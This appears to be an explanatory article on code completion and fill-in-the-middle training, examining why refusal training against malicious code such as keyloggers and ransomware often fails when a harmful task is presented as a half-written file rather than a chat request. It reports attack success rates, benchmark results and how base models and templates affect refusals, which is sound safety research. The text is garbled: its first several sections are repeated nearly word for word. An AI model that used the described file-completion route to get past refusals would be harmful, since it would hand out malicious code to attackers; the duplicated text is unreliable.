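# Code completion, fill-in-the-middle and the refusal of malicious code

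## Three ways to ask a model for code

Large language models write code in two main settings. In a chat, a person describes a program and the model replies with code. In an editor, the model receives the current file and suggests what comes next or what belongs in a gap, which is called code completion. Companies that release chat models usually train them to refuse some requests, including requests for malicious code. Malicious code is code intended to do harm, such as ransomware or a keylogger that secretly records what someone types. This training does not always carry over to code completion. A model may refuse to write a keylogger when a user asks for one, but the same model or a closely related one may supply the missing function when given the task as a half-written program.

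In *RMCBench* (2024), a test of language models on malicious-code tasks, the models refused on average 40.36% of requests made in words and 11.52% of tasks whose input was already code. A gap like this could have several causes. The model completing the code may not have been trained to refuse, a chat model may refuse only when the usual markers of a conversation surround the request, or a half-written file may state the harm less plainly than a sentence would. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and the two percentages alone don't show which is responsible.

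### One function, several strings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to minimize −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over a very large body of text and code, so that the token that actually came next gets a high probability. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Developers call a model at this stage a base model. According to *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026), it learns the statistical regularities of programming languages, namely syntax, structure and common patterns. The formula does not take into account what the code is for, so the model learns to predict ransomware the same way it learns to predict a sorting routine.

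An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on pairs of instructions and responses, usually with some training to refuse harmful instructions. Most model families include both base and instruction-tuned versions.

Take a small harmless function:

```python
def average(numbers):
    """Return the arithmetic mean of a list of numbers."""
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
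```

In completion mode, the model receives only the first two lines, with no instruction. It writes the last two lines because files with this opening tend to continue that way.

In fill-in-the-middle, or infilling, the model receives the first two lines and the last one, and writes the line between them. The calling software puts one marker before the opening part, another before the closing part, and a third at the end, where the model begins to write. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) describes this order as prefix, suffix, middle. Developers train a model to infill during pretraining by splitting documents into three parts and moving the middle to the end, so infilling is still next-token prediction on a rearranged string.

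In chat mode, a user types a sentence such as "Write a Python function that returns the mean of a list of numbers." The software wraps that sentence in a chat template, which turns a conversation into one string by adding special markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's turn. A system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, often comes first. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) defines the alternative, a non-chat template, as the same content without the control markers.

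In all three cases the model continues a string. The string differs, and often the model does too. People who run a model on their own machine assemble the string and can leave out the chat template, whereas a hosted chat service adds it for the user.

A hybrid approach is to describe an infilling task in words in a chat message. In a harmless example from *From Output to Evaluation* (2025), the message presents the code before and after the gap and asks for a middle that completes the program without syntax errors. Engineers resort to this because the mandatory chat template conflicts structurally with the infilling markers, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Completion to Editing*. The results are often poor. Zhang and colleagues measured losses of up to 59.0% on standard completion benchmarks when they prompted chat models to infill, and Chang and colleagues found that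 instruction tuning tends to weaken infilling even when the model receives the proper markers. *Copilot Arena* (2025) attributes the problem in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two popular models of the time, to their developers having trained them to write from left to right and not to fill gaps.

This matters for safety because it gives makers of code editors a practical reason to use a base model for completion. Zhang and colleagues write that infilling tools typically rely on base models that lack the safety training of chat models.

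### What counts as a refusal

The simplest refusal is a short reply that declines the request and provides nothing else. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls this a hard refusal and describes the training behind it as a yes-or-no judgement on the user's request, with full answers to safe requests and none to unsafe ones. The paper proposes training on the safety of the output instead. The difference matters for completion because an unfinished file may contain no request to judge, but completing it always produces an output.

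The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that end in a harmful answer. The two need not add up to 100%, because a weak model may repeat the question or write code that does not run, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a classifier to label each response separately for refusal and for harmful content. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades (full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance, full compliance) and merges them into two for part of the analysis. Half a program with a warning attached could fall into either of the two merged grades. The strictest studies count only execution-verified harm, which means that someone ran the code and it did what the request asked.

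Both rates also depend on the judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or, most often, another language model. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. None came with a standard statistic for rater agreement on the refusal labels. For one of them, MalwareBench, its makers compared automatic judges with human labels on 300 responses and found that GPT-4o agreed about 80.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 67.3%. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different collections do not measure the same thing, and they decline to pool them. A comparison within one study, where the same judge scores both sides, is more reliable.

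Refusals are harder to detect in code completion than in chat. In the 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too*, Connor Kissane and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and they warned that this rule probably misses some refusals by base models. An infilling model has no turn in which to apologise. It comes closest to declining when it leaves the gap empty or fills it with a comment or harmless code, and a check for apologetic phrases would count all of these as compliance.

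### Malicious code and insecure code

Much of the research on code security concerns insecure code rather than malicious code. Insecure code is written for an ordinary purpose but contains an exploitable flaw, for example a login page that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. Young and Moody distinguish refusal tests, which check whether the model declines to write a harmful program, from vulnerability tests, which give the model an everyday task and check the resulting code for flaws.

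The requests in a vulnerability test are harmless, so refusing one would be an error. A model might refuse to write ransomware yet write insecure login pages, or the reverse. Young and Moody say that a substantial fraction of the benchmarks described as code security measure only whether a model avoids flaws in its code. They left several well-known ones out of their review for that reason, including CodeSecEval and SecRepoBench.

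GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant whose inline suggestions appear at or near the cursor as a developer types. GitHub's *Application card* for that feature lists the risks in its safety evaluations: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks and code vulnerability. The list has no separate entry for malicious code. Malicious code may come under jailbreaks, or under the harmful content that GitHub says its filters also block, but a filter for insecure code doesn't show that the product would withhold code for a keylogger.

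Malicious requests also differ in whether they ask for information, such as how a keylogger works, or for code, such as a working keylogger. Young and Moody report, from their own unpublished benchmark, that thirteen specialised coding models refused nearly all the requests for information but complied much more often with matched requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. If a study compares informational chat questions with files to complete, part of any difference comes from asking for code instead of information, rather than from completion.

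### Contrasts A, B and C

Three different comparisons can all produce the headline that a model refuses in chat and complies in an editor.

| Contrast | One side | Other side | What a gap would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A model without refusal training, in completion mode | A chat-trained model, in chat mode | Mainly the effect of refusal training |
| B | A chat-trained model with its chat template | The same model without the template | Refusal depends on the conversation markers |
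| C | A plain request in a chat | A file to finish, put to the same model in a chat | Refusal depends on how the user presents the task |

Contrast A compares two different models, so it is weak evidence about the interface. If a base model completes a keylogger and its chat-trained sibling declines to write one, the most likely explanation is that nobody trained the base model to decline. Zhang and colleagues ran a benchmark of attacks against code completion tools. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against base models using infilling, and 20% of the time or less against instruction-tuned versions of the same models using a search-and-replace format. This difference is useful to anyone choosing a model for an editor, but the model and the format changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

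Base models refuse some harmful requests even before they are trained to do so. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, took the common view that they do not. Kissane and colleagues then gave three base models 100 harmful instructions and found that they refused 48% on average, against 90% for the corresponding chat models. Commenters on their post pointed out that the training data for some recent base models includes instruction-and-answer examples or has had unsafe text filtered out. That cannot fully explain the result, since one of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. But the instructions were general and written as a dialogue with an assistant, and a model trained to predict text may well predict that an assistant would refuse. A half-written Python file contains no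 assistant, so I would not expect base models to refuse to complete one at a similar rate.

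## Three ways to ask a model for code

Large language models write code in two main settings. In a chat, a person describes a program and the model replies with code. In an editor, the model receives a file and proposes what comes next or what belongs in a gap. This is called code completion. Companies that release chat models usually train them to refuse some requests, including requests for malicious code, which is code meant to do harm, such as ransomware or a keylogger that secretly records what someone types. This training does not always carry over from one setting to the other. A model may refuse to write a keylogger when a user asks for one, but the same model, or a close relative of it, may supply the missing function when given a half-written one.

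*RMCBench* (2024) tested language models on malicious-code tasks. On average, the models refused 40.36% of requests made in words and 11.52% of tasks whose input was already code. The gap may exist because nobody trained the completing model to refuse, or because a chat model refuses only when the usual markers of a conversation surround the request. The harm may also be less obvious in a half-written file than in a sentence. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and these percentages alone cannot show which causes are responsible.

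### One function, several strings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to minimize −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over a very large body of text and code, so that the token that actually came next gets a high probability. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Developers call a model at this stage a base model. According to *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026), it learns the statistical regularities of programming languages: syntax, structure and common patterns. The formula doesn't take into account what the code is for, so the model is trained to predict ransomware in the same way as a sorting routine.

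An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on pairs of instructions and responses, usually with some training to refuse harmful instructions. Most model families come in both versions.

Take a small harmless function:

```python
def average(numbers):
    """Return the arithmetic mean of a list of numbers."""
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

In completion mode, the model receives only the first two lines, with no instruction. It writes the last two because files that begin with those lines tend to continue that way.

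In fill-in-the-middle, or infilling, the model receives the first two lines and the last one, and writes the line between them. The calling software puts one marker before the opening part, another before the closing part, and a third at the end, where the model begins to write. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) gives this order as prefix, suffix, middle. Developers prepare a model for infilling during pretraining by splitting documents into three parts and moving the middle to the end, so the task is still next-token prediction on a rearranged string.

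In chat mode, a user types a sentence such as "Write a Python function that returns the mean of a list of numbers." The software wraps that sentence in a chat template, a set of special markers that turn a conversation into one string. The markers open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's. A system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, often comes first. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) defines the alternative, a non-chat template, as the same content without the control markers.

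In all three cases the model continues a string. The string differs, and often the model does too. People who run a model on their own machine assemble the string themselves and can leave out the chat template, whereas a hosted chat service adds it for the user.

A hybrid method describes an infilling task in ordinary language in a chat message. In a harmless example from *From Output to Evaluation* (2025), the message gives the code before and after the gap and asks for a middle that completes the program without syntax errors. Engineers use this method because the mandatory chat template conflicts structurally with the infilling markers, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues explain in *From Completion to Editing* (2026). The results are often poor. Zhang and colleagues measured losses of up to 59.0% on standard completion benchmarks when they prompted chat models to infill, and Chang and colleagues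 found that instruction tuning often weakens infilling even when the model receives the proper infilling markers. *Copilot Arena* (2025) adds that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two popular models of the time, infilled poorly because their developers had trained them to write from left to right, without practice at filling gaps.

This matters for safety because it gives the makers of code editors a practical reason to use a base model for completion. Zhang and colleagues report that infilling tools typically rely on base models that lack the safety training of chat models.

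### What counts as a refusal

The simplest refusal is a short reply that declines and provides nothing else. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls this a hard refusal and describes the training behind it as a yes-or-no judgement on the user's request, in which safe requests get a full answer and unsafe ones get none. The paper proposes training on the safety of the output instead. This matters for code completion because an unfinished file may contain no request to judge, but it always leads to an output.

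The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that end in a harmful answer. The two need not add up to 100%, because a weak model may repeat the question or write something that does not run, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a classifier to label each response separately for refusal and for harmful content. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades (full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance, full compliance) and merges them into two for part of the analysis, where half a program with a warning attached could fall into either group. The strictest studies count only execution-verified harm, which means that someone ran the code and it did what the request asked.

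Both rates also depend on the judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. None included a standard statistic for how much raters agreed on the refusal labels. MalwareBench did include a comparison of automatic judges with human labels on 300 responses, in which GPT-4o agreed with the human labels about 80.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 67.3%. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different collections do not measure the same thing, and they decline to pool them. A comparison within one study, where the same judge scores both sides, is more reliable.

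Refusals are harder to detect in code completion than in chat. In the 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too*, Connor Kissane and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and they warned that this rule may miss some refusals by base models. An infilling model has no turn in which to apologise. The closest it comes to refusing is leaving the gap empty or filling it with a comment or harmless code, and a phrase list would count most of those responses as compliance.

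### Malicious code and insecure code

Much of the research called code security concerns insecure code rather than malicious code. Insecure code is written for an ordinary purpose but contains an exploitable flaw. For example, a login page might paste a visitor's input straight into a database command. Young and Moody distinguish refusal tests, which check whether a model declines to write a harmful program, from vulnerability tests, which give the model an everyday task and check the resulting code for flaws.

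In a vulnerability test the request is harmless, so a refusal would be an error. A model might refuse to write malware without writing secure login pages, or the reverse. Young and Moody say that a substantial fraction of self-described code security benchmarks measure only whether models avoid flaws, so they left several out of their review, including CodeSecEval and SecRepoBench.

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that shows inline suggestions at or near the cursor as a developer types. GitHub's *Application card* for this feature lists the risks covered by its safety evaluations: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks and code vulnerability. The list has no separate entry for malicious code. Malicious code may come under jailbreaks, or under the harmful content that GitHub says its filters also block, but a filter for insecure code does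 not show that Copilot would withhold a keylogger.

Malicious requests can also ask for either information, such as how a keylogger works, or code, such as a working keylogger. Young and Moody report, from their own unpublished benchmark, that thirteen specialised coding models refused nearly all the requests for information but complied more often with matched requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. If a study compares chat requests for information with files to complete, part of any difference may come from this gap rather than from completion.

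### Contrasts A, B and C

Three different comparisons can all produce the headline that a model refuses in chat and complies in an editor.

| Contrast | One side | Other side | What a gap would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A model without refusal training, in completion mode | A chat-trained model, in chat mode | Mainly the effect of refusal training |
| B | A chat-trained model with its chat template | The same model without the template | Refusal depends on the conversation markers |
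| C | A plain request in a chat | A file to finish, put to the same model in a chat | Refusal depends on how the user presents the task |

Contrast A compares two different models, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of the interface. If a base model completes a keylogger and its chat-trained version declines to write one, the most likely explanation is that nobody trained the base model to decline. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a benchmark of attacks against code completion tools. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against base models using infilling, and 20% of the time or less against instruction-tuned versions of the same models using a search-and-replace format. That difference is large and useful to anyone choosing a model for an editor, but the model and the format changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

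Base models also refuse some harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues gave three base models 100 harmful instructions and found that they refused 48% on average, against 90% for the corresponding chat models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, had taken the common view that base models do not refuse. Commenters on Kissane's post pointed out that the pretraining data for some recent base models includes instruction-and-answer examples or has had unsafe text filtered out. That can't fully explain the result, because one of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. But the instructions were general ones, written as a dialogue with an assistant, and a model trained to predict text may well predict that the assistant would refuse. A half-written Python file contains no assistant,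 so there is little reason to expect the 48% rate to apply when a model completes one.

Contrast B removes the chat template's markers while keeping the model and, in its clean form, the wording the same. If refusals then drop, the model has learned to refuse more reliably inside a conversation than outside one, and a product that calls it without the template loses some of the protection its developers trained in. If refusals hold steady, the markers make little difference for that model. A researcher who also rewrites the request as a code file can't tell which of the two changes affected refusals. Reporting the rates of both refusals and harmful answers also helps, because a chat-trained model without its template may ramble, and both rates could then fall.

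Budathoki and colleagues' experiment resembles contrast B, but it varied the chat template only during training. They trained small instruction-tuned models to imitate larger ones on harmless data, with or without the template, and then tested every model with it. For one model, Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 16.04% to 51.36% after training with the template, but only to 19.18% after training without it. The template's markers evidently matter during training, but the experiment did not test how the models would respond if the markers were missing from the prompt.

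In contrast C, both versions of the task use the chat template, so a missing template cannot explain a gap between them. RMCBench's figures belong here because its code tasks paired malicious code with an instruction in ordinary language. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the task itself. The file may name the harm less directly, it already contains some of the harmful code, and finishing it resembles routine editing. How directly a request is worded can have a large effect on its own. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one chat model answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when the same intent was worded indirectly. A fair test of contrast C therefore has to use a file and a request that state their purpose equally openly.

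The gap is also sometimes reversed. RedCode, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents (assistants that run commands and work over many steps), gives risky instructions both in ordinary language and as code. According to Young and Moody, the agents rejected the ordinary-language versions less often than the code versions. This does not contradict RMCBench, because running a risky snippet is a different task from completing a malicious file, but it counts against the idea that code input alone stops models from refusing.

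GitHub says that Copilot's inline suggestions come from models fine-tuned for the task, and that a system prompt enforces its content policies, with a mandated refusal response for requests that may breach them. What looks like bare completion to the developer can therefore reach the model with added instructions. Someone who tests a commercial editor by opening a file and reading the suggestions usually cannot tell which model answered or what string it received, and so cannot say whether a difference from the chat window is a case of A, B or C.

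## How fill-in-the-middle models are trained and called

A model learns to fill gaps through a change in its training data, while its architecture and next-token loss stay the same. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which was developed at OpenAI and later adopted by code models such as StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The procedure addresses a limit of ordinary left-to-right models, which can use only the text before the point where they write. A programmer who adds an import statement at the top of a file, or finishes a function halfway down, also has code after that point, and this later code often determines what belongs in the gap.

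### From a file to a training string

The procedure runs on the files in the training data before the model sees them.

1. A program decides at random whether to transform a file. Bavarian and colleagues transformed half the files in their main runs and left the others in their normal order.
2. It cuts a chosen file at two random points, which gives a prefix, a middle and a suffix. Each is a third of the file on average.
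3. It converts each piece into tokens separately, puts the pieces and their markers in the infilling order, and adds an end token.

Take a function that converts temperatures:

```python
def to_fahrenheit(celsius):
    """Convert a temperature from Celsius."""
    scaled = celsius * 9 / 5
    return scaled + 32
```

Suppose the first cut falls just after `scaled = ` and the second falls inside the word `scaled` on the last line. With the marker tokens described in words, the training string is:

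```text
(prefix marker)  def to_fahrenheit(celsius):
                     """Convert a temperature from Celsius."""
                     scaled = 
(suffix marker)  aled + 32
(middle marker)  celsius * 9 / 5
                     return sc
(end token)
```

The second cut splits a word because the program picks its cutting points between characters and ignores lines and syntax. In a test on models of about 411 million parameters, Bavarian and colleagues found that a model trained only on gaps made of whole lines passed 1.5% of tasks with randomly placed gaps, while a model trained on character-level cuts passed 32.1%. The second model did almost as well as the first on whole-line gaps. Real editing often produces gaps that start or end partway through a line, for example when a programmer roughly deletes some code and asks for a replacement.

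When an editor calls the trained model on this example, the model reads `aled + 32` before it writes anything. The last line already adds 32, so the middle should only do the multiplication and then return a variable whose name ends in `aled`. A left-to-right model that reads only the prefix might write the whole formula on one line, and the leftover code would then add 32 a second time.

### What the loss rewards

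Write P, M and S for the prefix, middle and suffix. Leaving out the markers, the loss on a transformed file is

−log p(P) − log p(S | P) − log p(M | P, S)

and the loss on the same file in its normal order is

−log p(P) − log p(M | P) − log p(S | P, M).

Both expressions add up the cost of predicting the same three pieces. They differ in what the model has already read when it reaches each piece. In the transformed file it has to predict the suffix without the middle, and then predicts the middle with the code on both sides in view. The last term of the first expression teaches infilling. It expands to

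log p(M | P, S) = Σ log p(mₜ | P, S, m₁ … mₜ₋₁),

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the tokens of the middle and the final one is the end token. Training pushes this quantity up.

Bavarian and colleagues found that, on identical documents, their models predicted the middle better when they could read the suffix, but predicted the document as a whole slightly worse in the rearranged order. Infilling is harder than ordinary completion because the new text has to fit the prefix, lead to a fixed ending and stop at the right place. The researchers also kept the loss on the prefix, suffix and middle, although only the middle teaches infilling. Preliminary experiments suggested that this was essential for keeping the model's ordinary left-to-right ability.

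"Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle" compared models trained with and without files rearranged for infilling, at eight sizes from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of code or ordinary text. When the loss was computed on all tokens, models trained with half their files rearranged did as well on left-to-right prediction as models trained without rearrangement. Raising the share to 90% improved infilling without harming left-to-right prediction, which suffered only at 100%. The paper recommends a share between 50% and 90%.

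Teaching a model to infill after pretraining took a lot of extra training. Researchers fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 100 billion tokens without any infilling, in sixteen different ways. Only one of the sixteen versions caught up with a model that had trained on infilling from the start, and it needed another 50 billion tokens, with 90% of files rearranged for infilling and the full original learning rate. Developers therefore have a strong reason to teach infilling during pretraining, which comes before any training to refuse.

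### Suffix first, and when to stop

The same paper introduces a variant that puts the suffix first, followed by the prefix and then the middle. Its main advantage is speed. A model can reuse stored intermediate results for text it has already processed, as long as nothing earlier in the string changes. In an editor, most changes happen at the end of the prefix, where the programmer is typing. Putting the suffix first keeps its stored results valid during typing, whereas with the prefix first, the model has to process the suffix again after each new character.

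The suffix-first order also did slightly better on the infilling tests, probably because the prefix runs straight into the middle with no marker between them. Bavarian and colleagues split their transformed files evenly between the two orders so that a single model could handle both. A model trained only on suffix-first strings passed 58.6% of single-line tasks when they called it in that order, but 2.3% of the same tasks when they put the prefix first. Changing the arrangement of markers can therefore make a model fail at almost all the infilling it could otherwise do.

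The end token signals to the calling software that the middle now connects to the suffix. Models often produce it too late. Many middles of different lengths could be valid, so the probability of stopping at any one point is lower than expected. The model may then write its own ending to the prefix, ignore the suffix, or repeat itself until it reaches its token limit. The paper recommends drawing several samples and preferring those that reach the end token.

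### Why a refusal has almost no place

For every transformed file, the training target is the text removed from the middle, whether the file is ransomware or a sorting routine. For a given prefix and suffix, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each possible middle appears there in the training data. A model trained this way would learn to refuse only as often as programmers had written refusals in the middle of harmful files, which must be close to never.

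The simplest way a model could still decline within a gap is to leave it empty by producing the end token immediately. During training, the middle is empty only when both cuts land on the same spot. If the program picks the two points independently, this happens about once in 3,000 cuts for a file of 3,000 characters, and nothing is missing from the code when it does. So the model gets a little practice at leaving a gap empty when the surrounding code already joins up, which it doesn't when a whole function is missing.

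The model could also stop early, after a harmless line or two. But models tend to stop too late, and the end token is supposed to mark a completed join with the suffix. Someone reading the suggestion would have trouble telling a deliberate early stop from a poor completion.

A comment or placeholder is perhaps the most natural form for a refusal. Programmers leave reminders and empty function bodies in their files, so the training data contains some, but these mark unfinished work rather than objections to the program. A comment can also break the file, because Python rejects a function whose body contains only a comment.

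Even if a model did decline in one of these ways, the software around it might hide the refusal. *From Output to Evaluation* prints the routine that cleans up model output on a standard set of single-line tasks. The routine skips blank lines and comments and keeps the first line of code, so it would discard an explanation written as a comment before the output was scored. When an editor draws several samples, a refusal is useful only if the model declines consistently. If a model declined in half of its samples, independently each time, a tool that drew five would receive at least one completion 97% of the time.

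The infilling string has no natural place for an operator's rules. A system prompt belongs to the chat template, and the model reads anything a tool maker adds to the prefix as part of the file. In *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that models trained on the infilling objective treat an instruction in a comment as background, like any other comment. They were writing about ordinary requests that models overlooked, but a comment that forbids malicious code would have the same problem.

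### Why completion tools favour base models

Putting an instruction-tuned model in the editor could add refusals, since refusal training usually comes with instruction tuning, but tool makers have mostly held back because such models fill gaps badly. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, compared the base and chat-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. The table gives the scores from their 2026 paper, in per cent.

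| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Qwen2.5-Coder base | Qwen2.5-Coder instruct | DeepSeek-V3 base | DeepSeek-V3 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | Identical to the original code | 57.1 | 23.4 | 61.9 | 39.0 |
| RepoEval | Identical to the original code | 51.6 | 31.1 | 63.6 | 37.7 |
| SAFIM | Mostly, passing tests | 70.6 | 38.5 | 79.6 | 60.0 |
| CrossCodeLongEval | Identical to the original code | 36.8 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 25.4 |
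| ExecRepoBench | Passing tests | 25.7 | 43.6 | 36.5 | 35.6 |

On the first three benchmarks, the relative drops from base to chat-trained versions range from 24.6% to 59.0%. The largest is Qwen2.5-Coder's, from 57.1 to 23.4.

The size of the gap needs careful interpretation because the base and chat-trained models differed in both training and prompt. The base models received the infilling markers, while the chat-trained models received a description of the task in ordinary language. Three of the benchmarks also require an exact match with the original code, which penalises a model that solves the problem differently. But on ExecRepoBench, which runs the code, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored well above the base version, and the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 were almost level.

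Part of the loss comes from extra text in the output. Chat-trained models have practised giving complete answers, and Sun and colleagues describe them repeating the suffix or adding unrelated code when they infill. *From Output to Evaluation* reports that the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen2.5-Coder passed none of SAFIM's control-flow tasks with its raw output, and 14.4% once the researchers had trimmed the excess. The same model did far better after further training.

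Larger and newer chat models have closed much of the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with ordinary-language prompts, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 57.5 on CrossCodeEval, 55.7 on RepoEval and 72.0 on SAFIM. It scored slightly above the Qwen2.5-Coder base model on all three, but below the DeepSeek-V3 base model. Quality is therefore becoming a weaker reason to avoid chat models, but speed remains a reason because a suggestion has to appear while the programmer is still typing. Sun and colleagues note that production systems favour small models for this reason, such as Mellum, JetBrains' completion model with 4 billion parameters.

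### Joining instructions to infilling

Bavarian and colleagues suggested in 2022 that instruction following and training on human feedback might help infilling models, because these models have no way to determine what length or style of completion the user wants. Researchers have since tried several ways of combining such training with infilling to get better completions, with safety at most a secondary aim.

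The most direct approach is to fine-tune an instruction-tuned model on infilling. *From Output to Evaluation*, a paper from NVIDIA, collected Python functions from GitHub and used another language model to split each one into a prefix, a middle and a suffix. This produced about a million pairs, each with an infilling request in words and the missing code as the answer. With its output trimmed, the 7-billion-parameter instruct model's score rose from 30.0% to 64.2% on one set of infilling tasks and from 13.5% to 45.5% on SAFIM. This seems to take much less training than Bavarian and colleagues' experience would suggest, probably because Qwen2.5-Coder had already been trained on infilling during pretraining, so the fine-tuning restored an existing ability.

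The researchers also fine-tuned the base versions, which ended up with nearly the same scores. A tool maker could therefore start from the model that has refusal training and lose almost no quality. The paper does not test whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning, and all million training answers supply the requested code. Budathoki and colleagues found that training Gemma 2 2B on harmless data tripled the attack success rate, which is a reason to check.

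Sun and colleagues went the other way and added instructions to the infilling string of a base model. Their method, instruction-aware infilling, gives the string a fourth section with its own marker. A programmer writes a specially marked comment such as "filter out negative numbers", and the editor lifts it out of the file and places it in that section. The training objective becomes

log p(M | P, S, I),

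where I is the instruction. To build training data, they took code samples from existing instruction datasets, chose one to three consecutive lines as the middle and asked GPT-4.1 to describe them in a sentence. They then fine-tuned base versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. With the same instructions available, the average pass rate rose from 87.8% to 94.7% on a set of short functions and from 14.7% to 20.7% on harder tasks from real repositories. Without an instruction, the models did as well as before or slightly better.

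The benchmarks behind these figures test whether the finished code works, and none of the headline results concerns refusals. The method does remove one obstacle to refusing, because the string now has a separate section for the programmer's intention. But the training target is still the missing code, so the model learns to follow instructions more closely whether or not they are harmful. On its own, the method could make harmful instructions more effective. To learn to refuse them, the model would need training examples in which a harmful instruction leads to something other than M.

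Zhang and colleagues propose search-and-replace infilling, which works in an ordinary chat without infilling markers. The software puts a comment at the cursor to mark where code is missing. The model first copies the lines around that comment into a block labelled as the text to search for, then writes a second block with the same lines completed. The editor replaces the original lines with the completed ones. Because the model rewrites about ten lines, it can also correct a mistake next to the gap, which standard infilling cannot do. Zhang and colleagues argue that chat models handle this format better than a plain request to infill because the models' training data contains many edits recorded in a similar form.

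The format helped most of the chat models Zhang and colleagues tested. Without extra training, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 39.0 to 56.1 on CrossCodeEval, and Qwen2.5-Coder's instruct version rose from 23.4 to 44.4. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 43.8 to 6.8, because Gemini models often failed to copy the existing lines exactly or left out the marker comment. To improve on these results, Zhang and colleagues trained their own models, SRI-Coder, on 20,000 search-and-replace examples and 60,000 general coding instructions. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored slightly above the Qwen2.5-Coder base model on CrossCodeEval and RepoEval, matched it on SAFIM, and ran at about the same speed. In the preprint, they wrote that the method had been applied to the whole Qwen3-Coder series, but the abstract of the published version omits this claim.

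Search-and-replace is the only one of the three lines of work with a reported safety test. In the attack test described earlier, chat models using it gave a harmful answer at most 20% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 5.5% of the simpler attacks and 7.1% of the more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues say that a safety instruction in the prompt, which standard infilling does not allow, brings the rates close to zero, but their results table has no row for it.

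The models in that test were the off-the-shelf chat versions, which still lagged behind the base models on most completion benchmarks. The SRI-Coder models caught up, but Zhang and colleagues trained them from base checkpoints, so they inherited no refusal training, and only 100 of the roughly 80,000 training examples concerned safety. The researchers also chose not to filter the missing code by content, so that the model would not favour easy patterns. They report no attack results for SRI-Coder, which leaves open whether a model can match base-model infilling and still refuse as often as a chat model.

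## What refusal training attaches to

Whether a chat model still refuses when used as a completion model depends on what it learned from refusal training. This training follows pretraining and, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), usually consists of some combination of supervised fine-tuning on instructions, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation.

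In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair a harmful request with a refusal, and the chat template joins the two into one string. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the part before the answer as

b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂,

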